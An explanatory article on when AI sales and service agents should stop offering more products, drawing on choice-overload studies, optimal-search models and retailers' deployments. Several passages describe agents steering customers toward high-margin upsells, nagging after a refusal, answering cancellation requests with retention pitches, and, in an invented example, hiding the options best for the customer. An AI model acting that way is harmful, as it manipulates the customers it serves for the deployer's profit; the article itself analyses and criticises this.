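# When an AI Sales or Service Agent Should Stop Offering More Options

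## What does an AI agent decide when it makes another offer?

An AI sales or service agent is a computer program that talks with a business's customers in ordinary language and acts on their requests, such as by finding products, filling a shopping cart, changing a delivery date or processing a cancellation. Most run on a large language model, a program that has learned how to continue a conversation from large amounts of text. Shop staff have always suggested more expensive models or mentioned warranties at the checkout. An agent can do the same in every conversation, at almost no cost per suggestion, so it matters a lot when the agent stops. Another offer may show the customer something better than what they've found. It may also take up their time, make them doubt a good decision and earn money for the business without benefiting them. A stopping rule determines when the agent makes no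 further offers.

Online retail sales are large, though AI agents so far are involved in only a small part of them. Americans spent $340.2 billion with online retailers in the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of all retail sales, according to Census Bureau figures in International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic in an analysis by the consultancy Bain, but that retail chains are investing heavily anyway.

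### The customer, the deployer and the developer

The customer is the person talking to the agent. The deployer is the business that provides the agent to customers and instructs it, such as a shop, an insurer or a telephone company. The developer is the company that trained the agent's language model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Many research papers call the customer the "user", and some developers' rules call the deployer the "operator".

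A deployer instructs its agent mainly through a system prompt, which the model receives before the customer's first message and which the customer normally never sees. A shop's prompt might give the agent a name and a tone, set out the returns policy, list the available tools (a product search, a cart, a refund form) and add a line such as "mention the protection plan before checkout". The model produces each reply from this prompt and the conversation so far. No deployer can foresee every turn, so the model has to judge much of the timing itself, including whether three laptops are enough, whether "I'll think about it" is a refusal, and whether a customer who has chosen would like to hear about something else. These judgments depend on how the developer trained the model. Developers also publish rules on what a deployer may have the model do to a customer.

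A store's own agent takes its instructions from the seller while it advises the buyer, so deciding when to stop making offers is harder for it than for a shopper's agent, which at least on paper serves only the shopper. Meta launched a shopper's agent, Muse, in September 2026, and twelve days later Amazon began blocking it from buying on Amazon's site. An Amazon spokesperson told International Business Times that such apps should respect a business's decision about whether to take part. Walmart took the opposite approach in October, announcing profiles and a gateway for outside assistants in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). The customer sets a spending limit for each one.

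### Four moments at which an agent can go on or stop

Before the customer chooses, the agent has to decide how many alternatives to show, and which ones. These decisions are part of choice architecture, which is how a seller or adviser presents options, including their number, order, wording and any preselection. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, describe language models as "emergent choice architects". In a shop, a manager decides where products go on the shelves. When a customer asks a model for a cordless drill, the model generates a short list of brands that no person selected, and the customer may never consider a brand that isn't on it. Malthouse and colleagues had the models name brands without web search or other retrieval tools, whereas a store's agent usually searches the store's own stock.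 The deployer therefore controls which products the agent can offer, but the model may still decide the length and order of the list.

The agent can also ask a question instead of adding an option. Visa had 22 personal AI agents make 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask, for instance whether the television had to work for gaming. Asking such a question would probably have helped the shopper more than suggesting another television.

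Once the customer has named the product they want, the agent can take them to checkout or propose something else. An upsell is an offer of a more expensive version of that product. An add-on is an extra product or service sold alongside the main purchase, such as insurance or a warranty, and offering one is also called cross-selling. Surfacing means raising an alternative after the customer has named their product. Any of these is an unsolicited offer if the customer did not ask for it. An agent can also make an offer without mentioning it, by placing an add-on in the cart so that the customer pays for it unless they remove it. The add-on is then the default, the option that takes effect if the customer does nothing.

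When a customer declines an offer, the agent can drop the matter or try again with a discount or a new reason. Repeating an offer or request after a refusal is nagging. The agent now has plain evidence of what the customer wants, which it lacked the first time, so a second attempt needs a better justification than the first.

The remaining moment comes when the customer wants to leave, usually by cancelling a subscription or a policy, and the agent replies with a retention offer, such as a discount, a pause or a cheaper plan. Yuma AI, which supplies support agents to online shops, shows this in an interactive demo on its sales page *Turn cancellation requests into saved subscribers with AI*. The agent confirms that the customer can cancel at any time without a fee. The customer asks to cancel, the agent replies by offering 20% off for three months, and the customer happily accepts. Some real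 customers would accept too, but others would find that they had asked to cancel and got a sales pitch.

### What the agents do at the end of 2026

The large retailers' agents now advise, fill carts and, within limits, buy. Amazon formed its agent, Alexa for Shopping, in May 2026 by combining its shopping assistant Rufus with its household assistant Alexa+. Amazon says customers can type questions to it in the main search bar, or have it compare products side by side, look up a year of price history or fill a cart from a photo of a shopping list. They can also schedule it to add pet food or paper towels to the cart every month for them to review and check out. It also handles service matters such as an unrecognised charge, a late refund or a subscription delivery that the customer wants to skip.

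According to Walmart, its Sparky assistant helps shoppers from the first search through to checkout, while a separate Customer Support Assistant routes enquiries and resolves common problems, increasingly from start to finish. Home Depot extended its assistant, Magic Apron, to all its stores in August. PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026) reported in November that retailers want these conversations to happen on their own sites, where they can keep customers and increase sales.

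Most agents still wait for the customer's approval before paying. With Amazon's Buy for Me, which places orders on other shops' websites, the shopper has to approve each purchase. With Auto Buy, the customer only names a target price, and the agent checks every half hour and places the order once the price meets it. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* treats this difference as the step from recommending to buying. OpenAI launched a payment service for its own agents, which act for the shopper, in November 2026, at first only for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the customer reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and approves with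 a face or fingerprint scan, though OpenAI means to give the agents more control over time. An approval step gives the customer a last chance to refuse, but only after the agent has chosen which products to show them.

Customers are warier than the retailers. Wahba reports that 54% of American adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction for them. Shoppers also turn down about six in ten products that AI assistants suggest, according to research covered by Broderick (2026) in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*. A rejected suggestion can help a shopper work out what they do want, but the shopper still has to read and dismiss it.

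### How the deployer earns

A deployer's simplest source of income is margin, the difference between what it pays for a product and what the customer pays. It may also earn commission for selling someone else's product, as often happens with insurance, or sell advertising inside the conversation. A sponsored option is a product whose sale earns the deployer an extra payment of any kind.

Advertising has moved quickly into shopping agents. According to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026), brands with existing campaigns on Amazon are automatically eligible to appear in Alexa for Shopping conversations. Amazon also sells prompts, short invitations in search results and on product pages that open a conversation with the agent about the advertised product. In this pitch to advertisers, Amazon reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with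 a prompt keep talking about that brand, and that adding prompts to a brand's advertisement raises conversions (roughly, the share of shoppers who go on to buy) by 6%. Walmart also runs advertisements in Sparky, after a brief pilot noted in EMARKETER's *Walmart bets on agentic AI with advertising assistant, Sparky ads*.

The agents also seem to increase sales. According to Wahba, Walmart said earlier in 2026 that Sparky's users spent 35% more per order than its average customer, and the consultancy Kearney credited Amazon's assistant with $12 billion in additional sales in 2025, or 2% of the company's business. Walmart's figure is enough to keep a retailer interested, but it doesn't show that the assistant caused the extra spending, because people choose whether to open it and those planning a big order may be more likely to do so.

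When an outside firm supplies the agent, that firm may have a stake in the next offer as well. Sierra builds customer service agents for other companies and charges by result. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists resolved support conversations, saved cancellations, upsells and cross-sells among the results it charges for. Under such a contract, the supplier can earn money both from ending a conversation well and from prolonging one. Elsewhere, Sierra describes an insurance company whose agent identifies customers who are leaning towards cancelling and makes them a personal offer before they decide, and an entertainment company whose agent makes offers to people who call to cancel.

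Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, accept that commercial suggestions may benefit people with limited attention by bringing up relevant products. They want to distinguish this help from conflicted influence, and they begin by measuring commercial influence in general as the probability that the system recommends a product with the commercial intervention minus the probability that it does so without it. A large difference shows that the intervention changed the recommendation, but not that it left the customer worse off. A related term, steering, means moving a customer's choice towards what pays the deployer, whether or not it suits the customer. Experiments suggest that conversational agents can do this without many people noticing.

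Qiu and Mei also distinguish paid advertising, where an outside company pays for influence, from a platform favouring its own products without outside payment. As of May 2026, the major general-purpose assistants that carried advertisements labelled them, and most kept them visibly separate from the answer. Such labels don't reveal when a store's agent favours the products with the highest margins, because that involves no advertisement to label.

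### An invented example: the $780 laptop

In this invented example, a customer asks a store's agent for a laptop under $900 for writing. The agent shows three, and the customer picks one at $780. The store earns 4% of the price on that laptop, 9% on a $1,050 model it also stocks, and 60% on a $149 protection plan.

| What the customer buys | Price | Store's share | Store earns |
|---|---|---|---|
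| The laptop they picked | $780 | 4% | $31.20 |
| The dearer laptop instead | $1,050 | 9% | $94.50 |
| The protection plan, on top of a laptop | $149 | 60% | $89.40 |

The store earns about $31 on the $780 laptop the customer picked, $94 on the more expensive laptop and $89 on the plan. Compared with going straight to checkout, the store earns $63.30 more if the agent persuades the customer to buy the more expensive laptop, and $89.40 more if the customer keeps the $780 laptop and adds the plan. If the customer buys the more expensive laptop and the plan, the store earns $183.90, nearly six times what it earns on the $780 laptop alone.

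An extra offer can also drive some customers away and still make the store money. Suppose that for each customer who accepts the upgrade, two others lose patience and leave without buying anything. The store gains $63.30 from the first and loses $62.40 on the other two, so it is 90 cents ahead. With the protection plan, at the same rate of loss, it is $27 ahead. This arithmetic leaves out customers who never come back, whom a prudent store would count but a manager with a quarterly sales target might not. The agent does not need to see any of these percentages, because the manager can read the table and write "always mention the plan" in the system prompt.

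The customer's side is much less clear. The more expensive laptop costs $270 more and exceeds the customer's limit by $150. Adding the plan to the $780 laptop brings the bill to $929, which is also too much if the $900 was meant to cover everything. A better keyboard or a longer-lasting battery might be worth the money to someone who writes all day, but worth nothing to someone who writes at a desk with their own keyboard. The plan's value depends on how likely the laptop is to break, what a repair would cost and whether the customer could easily pay for one. The agent could ask about some of this, but so far it knows only that the customer wants to write, had $900 in mind and chose the $780 laptop out of three.

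## Do more options help or hurt the person choosing?

In the standard economic model of choice, an extra option can't make anyone worse off, because a person who dislikes it can ignore it. The extra option may also be the best one, and a longer list shows the customer more of what is for sale. Psychologists reply that ignoring options takes effort. As a list grows, its best items also tend to become more alike, so the customer finds it harder to justify picking any one of them and has to give up a more attractive runner-up. Choice overload occurs when adding options makes people less likely to choose, or less satisfied with what they chose. Researchers have disagreed since 2000 about how often it happens.

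### The jam table and the attempts to repeat it

The modern dispute began with Iyengar and Lepper's *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000). As Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd recount in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams at the entrance of an upscale grocery store. Each visitor to the table received a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. The table with 24 jams attracted more people, but only 3% of them used the coupon to buy a jam, compared with 30% at the table with 6.

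Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from either 6 or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those with 6. When the researchers offered a box of chocolates instead of money as payment for taking part, 12% of the group with 30 options took the chocolates, compared with 48% of the group with 6. A customer may enjoy choosing from a long list and still be less happy with what they pick.

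Other researchers had trouble getting the same results. Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people and found no harm from the larger display. Greifeneder found no difference between small and large sets of exotic chocolates, and a replication attempt with jelly beans also failed.

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd then pooled 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants in 63 conditions. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. For each condition, they divided the difference between the two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. A positive number means overload, and a negative one means people did better with more options. The jam study scores 0.77, which is large. The average over all 63 conditions was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), so the number of options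 made almost no difference on average.

The individual results varied more than chance would explain. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.12, a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the effects follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie between −0.33 and 0.37, so longer lists do moderate harm in some settings and moderate good in others. But when the researchers dropped the six highest and six lowest results, most of the unexplained variation disappeared and the average stayed at zero. Journal articles also reported more overload than unpublished manuscripts did, which suggests that journals were more likely to publish the surprising result.

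### Four conditions that make overload more likely

*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 people to find when large sets of options do harm. It found four factors that each had a reliable effect.

Preference uncertainty is how unsure customers are about what they want. Someone who asks for "a decent camera" is much more uncertain than someone who wants a waterproof one under $300. In one experiment in Scheibehenne and colleagues' collection, people chose from 4 or 16 chocolates. The larger selection helped people who already had an ideal chocolate in mind (−0.36) and hurt those who didn't (0.72).

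Choice set complexity concerns the options themselves. A customer can easily choose among ten kettles if one is both the cheapest and the best reviewed. Choosing among ten phones is harder if one has the best camera and another the longest battery life, because the customer has to decide how much battery life to give up for a better camera.

Decision task difficulty comes from the circumstances of the choice, such as a time limit or the amount of detail about each product. A customer buying a present ten minutes before the delivery deadline faces a difficult task even if the products are simple. Scheibehenne and colleagues report an experiment in which people chose from 6 or 30 pencils. The larger set did no harm when the descriptions covered one attribute, but it produced strong overload (0.81) when they covered six. In another experiment, a large set of chocolates had little effect on people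 who could take their time (0.08) but a very large effect on people in a hurry (1.21), although the exact figures mean little because each condition had only 21 people. An agent that gives nine specifications for every product may overload a customer who could have handled the same list with two specifications per product.

The last factor is the decision goal. Overload is more likely when customers want to get the choice over with, as when replacing a broken washing machine, than when they are looking through garden furniture for ideas. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, distinguish these as purchasing and browsing. Customers who are browsing feel less pressure to get the decision right and have less to gain from a well-matched product.

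Chernev and colleagues report that overload is significant overall once they take these factors into account. This finding and the earlier average of zero can both be right, because opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose a long list lowers satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations among customers who don't know what they want, and raises it by the same amount among those who do. With equal numbers of each, the average effect would be zero, even though the list affected everyone. With 60% uncertain customers, it would be a drop of 0.08 standard deviations. An overall figure therefore depends heavily on which people and products the researchers tested.

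The two teams also agree in part. Scheibehenne and colleagues found that expertise or clear prior preferences moved the result by half a standard deviation in favour of larger sets. They could run this statistical test only on features they could code for all their experiments, so they discussed time pressure and the number of attributes separately. They found no condition that reliably produced overload on its own. The four factors give an agent reason to suspect overload, and it can often check for them by asking what the customer needs or whether they are in a hurry.

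### A best number that moves

Zhang and Xu explain the conflicting experiments with a curve in which satisfaction rises and then falls as options are added. More options give the customer a better match, but they also require more effort and leave more room for regret. Satisfaction peaks where the next option adds as much trouble as benefit. Most experimenters compared only two list lengths, so their results depended on where those lengths lay on the curve.

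As a simple example of such a curve, with invented numbers, suppose satisfaction with X options is 4√X − cX, where 4√X is the benefit, which grows more and more slowly, and c is the trouble each option causes. One more option adds about 2/√X in benefit and c in trouble, so satisfaction peaks at X = (2/c)². Now suppose three experimenters each compare 6 options with 24 but recruit different kinds of customers.

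| Trouble per option (c) | Best number of options | Satisfaction with 6 | Satisfaction with 24 | What the experimenter reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16 | 6.8 | 7.6 | More is better |
| 0.54 | about 14 | 6.6 | 6.6 | No effect |
| 0.80 | about 6 | 5.0 | 0.4 | Choice overload |

A long enough list would hurt all three groups, but only the third experimenter finds overload. The second group's best number of options is only slightly lower than the first's, but that difference is enough to make the effect disappear.

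Some experiments that tested more than two list lengths found that satisfaction or purchases peaked at a middling number of options. *No Such Thing as Too Much Chocolate* (Moser, Phelan and colleagues, 2017) cites two of them. In one, people were most satisfied when choosing from 10 or 15 gift boxes, rather than 5 or 30. In the other, people were most likely to buy a pen when they saw between 8 and 14 pens. But when Scheibehenne and colleagues fitted a single curve with a peak to their 63 results, it explained only 2% of the variation. This would be expected if the best number of options differs by product and by group of people.

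Zhang and Xu tested this idea on the published experiments by arranging them by the average size of the two sets and comparing how widely the results differed at each point. The results differed most in the middle. This is what we would expect if circumstances moved the peak, because the same two sizes might both be too large for one group and too small for another. If circumstances only made the curve steeper or flatter, experiments near the shared peak would all find small effects, and results would differ most among very small or very large sets. The evidence is indirect, because it compares different experiments rather than giving similar people lists of many lengths, but a moving peak accounts for both the average near zero and the wide spread around it.

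Zhang and Xu suggest that a firm might offer few options while customers are unfamiliar with a product and more as they get to know it. Unlike a shop, an agent can do this for each customer, starting with a short list and adding to it once the customer has learned how the options differ.

### The Alibaba experiment

Most of these experiments involved fewer than a hundred people choosing sweets, pens or similar things. *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 1.6 million consumers who were shopping for themselves. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, it ran for two months in 2020 on the marketplaces of Alibaba, the Chinese retail platform. When a customer asked a seller about a product but did not buy within five minutes, Alibaba's system sent a follow-up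 message. The researchers varied whether this message showed only the product the customer had asked about or followed it with one, two or three similar products chosen by an algorithm.

Customers were most likely to buy when the message contained two products, and less likely when it contained three or four. Long and colleagues attribute as much as 64% of this fall to people who never clicked on any of the recommended products. The longer list on Alibaba put people off looking at the products, whereas the larger display in the jam study drew people in but they then failed to buy.

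The fall was larger for expensive products and on workdays. It was largest for beauty products, electronics, and food and drink, and smaller for clothing and accessories. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers suspect the cause is anticipated regret: with more products to choose from, people worry more about picking the wrong one, and some put off or abandon the decision.

Nocke and Rey's *Consumer Search and Choice Overload* derives a similar pattern from a mathematical model. Consumers in the model have to search to learn each product's price and how much they would like it, and fewer of them start searching when the seller's product line is larger. The paper also shows that a seller who can recommend products may profit from leaving some noise in the recommendations, which makes consumers' search less well directed. A store that sets its agent's list length by profit alone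 might therefore not choose the list that is easiest to use.

The Alibaba experiment is strong evidence about sales, because the researchers varied the number of products and recorded what people bought with their own money. It is much weaker evidence about whether customers were better off, because Long and colleagues measured purchases of the recommended products. A customer who ignored a message with four products may have missed a good purchase, but they may also have bought something better elsewhere or realised they didn't need the product. Some who bought after seeing two may have regretted it. To learn whether customers were better off, a retailer would have to look at returns or ask customers some weeks later whether they were still happy with their purchase.

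It also doesn't follow that a sales agent should always show two products. These customers had asked about one particular product and then stopped, and they hadn't asked for recommendations. An agent that follows up on an unfinished purchase is in a similar position. But a customer who has just asked to see some laptops expects a list, and may well be willing to read about more than two.

### When people like long lists

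Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Decisions with ChatGPT* that people responded well to very long lists if they came from a chatbot. In February and March 2023, they asked Americans to imagine that they had requested recommendations from ChatGPT, and showed them a screenshot of the answer. In one study, 315 people saw a list of 3, 30 or 60 popular songs. Average satisfaction rose from 4.74 out of 7 with 3 songs to 5.17 with 60, and the intention to buy one of the songs rose from 3.32 to 3.83. Satisfaction was highest with 60 songs even though people thought that was more than ideal, rating the number of songs 5.41 on average on a scale where 4 was ideal and 7 was too many.

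In another study in the series, on sights to visit in Kyoto, the effect of a longer list depended on who had made it. When the list came from ChatGPT, people's intention to visit the places rose from 4.84 with 3 suggestions to 5.28 with 70, a difference just short of statistical significance. When it came from a friend who knew the city, intention peaked at 5.80 with 20 suggestions and fell to 5.24 with 70. In a further study, people liked 10 and 60 suggestions from ChatGPT about equally, but satisfaction with an online travel agency's suggestions fell from 5.13 with 10 to 4.04 with 60. Kim and colleagues think people see a long list from ChatGPT as more accurate because they assume it was tailored to their request.

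A shop should be careful about applying this to its own agent. Nobody in these studies had to buy or visit anything. A listener can play all 60 songs and a tourist can see a dozen temples, but someone who needs a laptop usually wants only one. ChatGPT was also only a few months old at the time and had no products to sell. Customers may see a store's agent as more like the travel agency, whose long list participants disliked.

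Moser and colleagues came closer to real shopping by building an online chocolate shop. Each of 611 people chose a bar from 12, 24, 40, 50, 60 or 72 kinds, and one in ten received their choice by post. The number of bars had little or no effect on how satisfied people were. Two-thirds chose a bar from below the first two rows of the page, so most people did not simply take the first one they saw. The bars differed mainly in flavour and all cost the same, so this was an easy choice by Chernev and colleagues' criteria. The researchers also analysed only people who had finished choosing, so they could not tell whether a longer page makes shoppers leave.

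In a field experiment with 23,165 consumers at two online retailers, a researcher had the recommendation program show only a few highly appealing products before moving on to less appealing ones. Compared with showing a long run of appealing products, this did not detectably harm how people chose or what they chose. An agent may therefore lose little by showing a few good matches first and keeping the rest for customers who want to continue looking.

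A large range can also attract customers and then make it harder for them to order. In *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments*, Natan studied an online food delivery platform and found that a growing selection brought in more new customers, but the customers who stayed placed orders less often. Natan explains the drop with a model in which paying attention to options takes effort, and estimates that showing some existing customers a smaller selection could increase revenue. This resembles the jam table, where the larger display attracted more people but sold less. A store with an agent can advertise thousands of products to attract customers, while the agent shows each customer only a handful.

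### What an agent can infer from a conversation

In these experiments, the best number of options ranged from two products in a follow-up message to dozens of songs, so a developer can't build a single correct number into an agent. The agent has to judge from what the customer says and does. Chernev and colleagues found that four measures of overload work equally well: lower satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the choice, and switching to another option. Each has a rough equivalent in conversation. A customer may say they are less sure than when they started, or that they should have taken the first option. They may say they'll come back later, or keep returning to a product they had ruled out. These signs are stronger evidence of overload if the customer is in a hurry, has no clear preference, or is comparing products on many features.

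Experimenters took these measures mainly from questionnaires and people's choices, so an agent that infers them from a chat is making a plausible guess. Putting off a purchase is especially ambiguous. Scheibehenne and colleagues note that people who don't choose may be procrastinating, may prefer what they already have, or may sensibly be waiting for something better. "I'll think about it" can also be a polite way of saying the price is too high. An agent that cuts the list whenever a customer hesitates will sometimes remove the product the customer was about to ask for.

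Other behaviour suggests that the customer wants more options. They may ask what else there is, reject everything shown for the same reason, or name a requirement that none of the products meets. If a customer says that all three laptops are too heavy, the agent has good reason to look for a fourth and can limit the search to lighter models.

When overload seems likely, the agent can shorten the list, describe the products by the two or three features the customer cares about, or sort them into groups. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite an experiment in which a larger selection lowered satisfaction only when the options were not already arranged in categories. The agent might also say which product fits best and why, or preselect one, although preselection has its own risks.

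In the invented laptop example, the customer showed no sign of overload or of wanting to see a fourth laptop. If they had gone back and forth between two of the three instead of picking one, the agent would probably have helped more by explaining how those two differ for someone who writes all day than by showing them the $1,050 model.

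## When is one more suggestion worth the customer's time?

In economists' models of optimal search, a customer should stop looking once the improvement they can expect from seeing another product is worth less than the trouble of looking at it.

### The cost and benefit of another look

In *The Economics of Information*, Stigler (1961) asked how many sellers a buyer should approach before buying. Suppose half the sellers charge $2 for an item and half charge $3. A buyer who asks one seller pays $2.50 on average. Asking a second seller lowers the expected best price by 25 cents, a third by 12.5 cents and a fourth by about 6 cents. Each enquiry takes about the same effort, mainly time, so the buyer should stop when the next one would save less than that effort is worth. If it is worth 10 cents, the buyer should ask three sellers. A buyer who wants ten of the item saves ten times as much per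 enquiry and should ask six.

Stigler also listed the prices that 27 Chicago dealers quoted for an identical Chevrolet in February 1959. They ranged from $2,350 to $2,515, with a standard deviation of $42. If such prices follow a bell curve, a second quote saves the buyer about $24 on average, a third saves about $12 more, and a tenth about $2 more.

A buyer who is new to a market doesn't know how much prices vary, so they can't tell how long to search. A store's agent can help because it can search the whole stock. If the remaining laptops under $900 are much like the three on the screen, telling the customer so may help them more than showing a fourth.

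Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a more general problem, in which the options differ and the searcher decides after each look whether to continue. The searcher faces a number of closed boxes. Opening a box costs something and reveals a reward, and at the end the searcher keeps only the best reward they have found. Each box has a reservation value, which is the value of the best option so far above which opening that box is not worth its cost. If a box costs c to open and contains an uncertain value v, its reservation value z satisfies

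c = E[max(v − z, 0)]

E is the average over everything the box might contain. The part in brackets is the improvement for someone who already has an option worth z. They gain v − z if the box contains something better, and nothing otherwise, because they can keep what they had. The reservation value is the z at which the average improvement equals the cost. Weitzman's full formula also allows for delay, which matters little in a chat.

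The searcher should next open the box with the highest reservation value, and stop when the best reward found so far is higher than the reservation value of every closed box. The next box to open may have worse average contents than another. In Weitzman's example, a company is considering two research projects. One would save it either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The other has a one in five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The first project is cheaper, faster and worth far more on its own (55.5 compared with 19.7). But the company does slightly better by starting with the second, because it can stop if that project succeeds and still try the first if it fails. Likewise, an agent may have good reason to show an unusual option early if the customer might love it and can dismiss it quickly.

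### A worked example

Suppose each option's value to the customer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and considering an option takes time worth 2 on the same scale. If the best option so far is worth z, the next one has a (100 − z)/100 chance of being better, and when it is better, the average gain is (100 − z)/2. The expected improvement is therefore (100 − z)²/200. This equals 2 when z = 80, so another suggestion is worth the customer's time only if the best option so far is worth less than 80.

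One option in five is worth more than 80, so the customer has to look at five on average to find one. That option is worth 90 on average, and subtracting 10 for the five looks leaves 80.

Suppose the agent decides when to stop but counts only part of the customer's time, perhaps because the deployer cares about the sale instead.

| Share of the customer's cost the agent counts | Agent stops above | Average looks | Average value of the option | Cost of looking | Customer nets |
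|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Half | 85.9 | 7.1 | 92.9 | 14.1 | 78.8 |
| A quarter | 90 | 10 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| A hundredth | 98 | 50 | 99 | 100 | −1 |
| None | 100 | Never stops | – | No limit | – |

An agent that values the customer's time at half its true worth leaves the customer only 1.2 points worse off, because the extra suggestions also lead to a better option. The loss is the same if the agent values that time at double its true worth and stops at about 72. This is reassuring, because nobody can measure exactly what a customer's time is worth. The harm becomes serious only when the agent gives that time almost no value.

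The agent can do more damage by dishonestly choosing which options to show, and a rule about when to stop does little to prevent that. Suppose the agent hides every option worth more than 80 to the customer because those products earn the store the least. Even if it stops at the best moment for the remaining options, the customer nets only 62.1, a loss of about 18 points. A customer who doesn't know about the hidden products and holds out for something worth more than 80 will never find it.

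### Settling for good enough

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* considers someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. If offers arrive one at a time and the seller must answer each before seeing the next, they can take the first that reaches $15,000. Simon (1978) described this as satisficing, which means stopping at the first option that meets one's aspiration level, or standard for how good an option must be. Simon doubted that people could estimate the costs and benefits of further search when a situation was already too complicated for them, whereas a satisficer only has to recognise an acceptable option.

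In the worked example, the best aspiration level is the reservation value, 80. A customer who accepts anything above 70 still nets 78.3 on average, so a rough standard works nearly as well as a calculated one.

Satisficing suits an agent because customers often state their standard. The customer in the laptop example wanted a machine for writing that was under $900, and the $780 model met both conditions. The agent can check this without estimating how much the customer values their time.

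However, a customer's standard can change during the search. Simon noted that aspiration levels rise when people find many good alternatives and fall when they find few. A customer who was happy with the $780 laptop may become dissatisfied with it after seeing the screen of the $1,050 model. They may have learned something about what they need, or the agent may have raised their standard to sell them a more expensive laptop. The search model can't be used to distinguish these cases because it assumes that each option has a fixed value to the customer.

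### Why a good agent should usually stop sooner

The worked example also assumed that the agent shows products in random order. A good agent starts with the most likely match, so each later suggestion is less likely to improve on it. Suppose the agent estimates that three laptops are worth 90, 85 and 80 points to a customer, and each estimate could be off by up to 10 points either way. If each look takes 2 points' worth of the customer's time, the laptops' reservation values are about 91, 86 and 81. The agent shows the first laptop and stops if the customer finds it worth more than 86, the second laptop's reservation value, which happens about 70% of the time. The customer needs about 1.3 looks on average, compared with five when the order was random.

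Weitzman also assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. But a customer who says a laptop is "too heavy" tells the agent something about every other laptop in the store. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favour boxes that reveal more about other boxes, though he found this hard to turn into a simple rule and warned that his rule "does not readily generalize". The agent can also ask a question, which Weitzman's searcher could not do.

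### Asking or recommending

Gorgias supplies online shops with an AI agent that handles about 200,000 customer messages a day. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (Jarboui and Memari, 2025) explains how the agent chooses between asking a question and recommending products. In an earlier version, a language model judged whether the customer's request was precise enough for a recommendation. The model was often wrong because it didn't have access to the whole catalogue. For example, "nails" is a vague request in a shop with hundreds of nail products but a precise one in a beauty shop that stocks only a few.

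The newer version searches the catalogue first. It scores the 50 closest products for relevance and divides each score by the total, so that the shares add up to 1. It then calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread:

B = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ / log 50

Here Pᵢ is the share of product i. B is 0 if one product has the whole share and 1 if all 50 have equal shares. When B is below a cutoff, the agent recommends the top product or a very small selection. Otherwise, it asks one or two questions to narrow the request.

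Jarboui and Memari based the cutoffs on shoppers' past searches. The product page a shopper visited next was among the system's top ten results about 60% of the time when B was below 0.3, 40% when it was between 0.3 and 0.8, and 20% when it was above 0.8. The deployer chooses among settings called "educational", "balanced" and "pushy". A higher cutoff makes the agent recommend products when it is less sure what the customer wants.

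In a trial with real customers, people had longer conversations with the new version than with the old one. Purchases rose slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Jarboui and Memari treat longer conversations as a success because they wanted to increase engagement. But a longer conversation takes more of the customer's time, and is worthwhile for them only if it leads to a better product. The trial measured conversation length and purchases, so it doesn't show whether customers found better products.

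The entropy rule can also make an agent ask pointless questions. Suppose ten nearly identical phone chargers have equal scores and the other 40 products score zero. B is then about 0.59, so an agent with a cutoff of 0.3 asks a question even though any of the ten would do. The agent should ask only if the answer could improve the recommendation enough to justify the customer's effort.

How a platform earns money may affect how much it asks customers. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) cites a model by Kumar and colleagues in which a platform that aims to maximise completed sales may ask little, while one that earns commission may ask more because asking more raises prices. The higher prices can cancel out what customers gain from a better match.

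### Customers who don't know what they want yet

A question helps only if the customer can answer it. Someone buying their first hiking boots may not know that tread depth affects which terrain they can walk on safely. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) sorts product features by what customers need before they can form a preference. Customers can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples of an experience feature first, and they need an explanation of a credence feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell.

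Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were imagining buying. Everyone wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. People differed in the kind of help they needed for a given feature.

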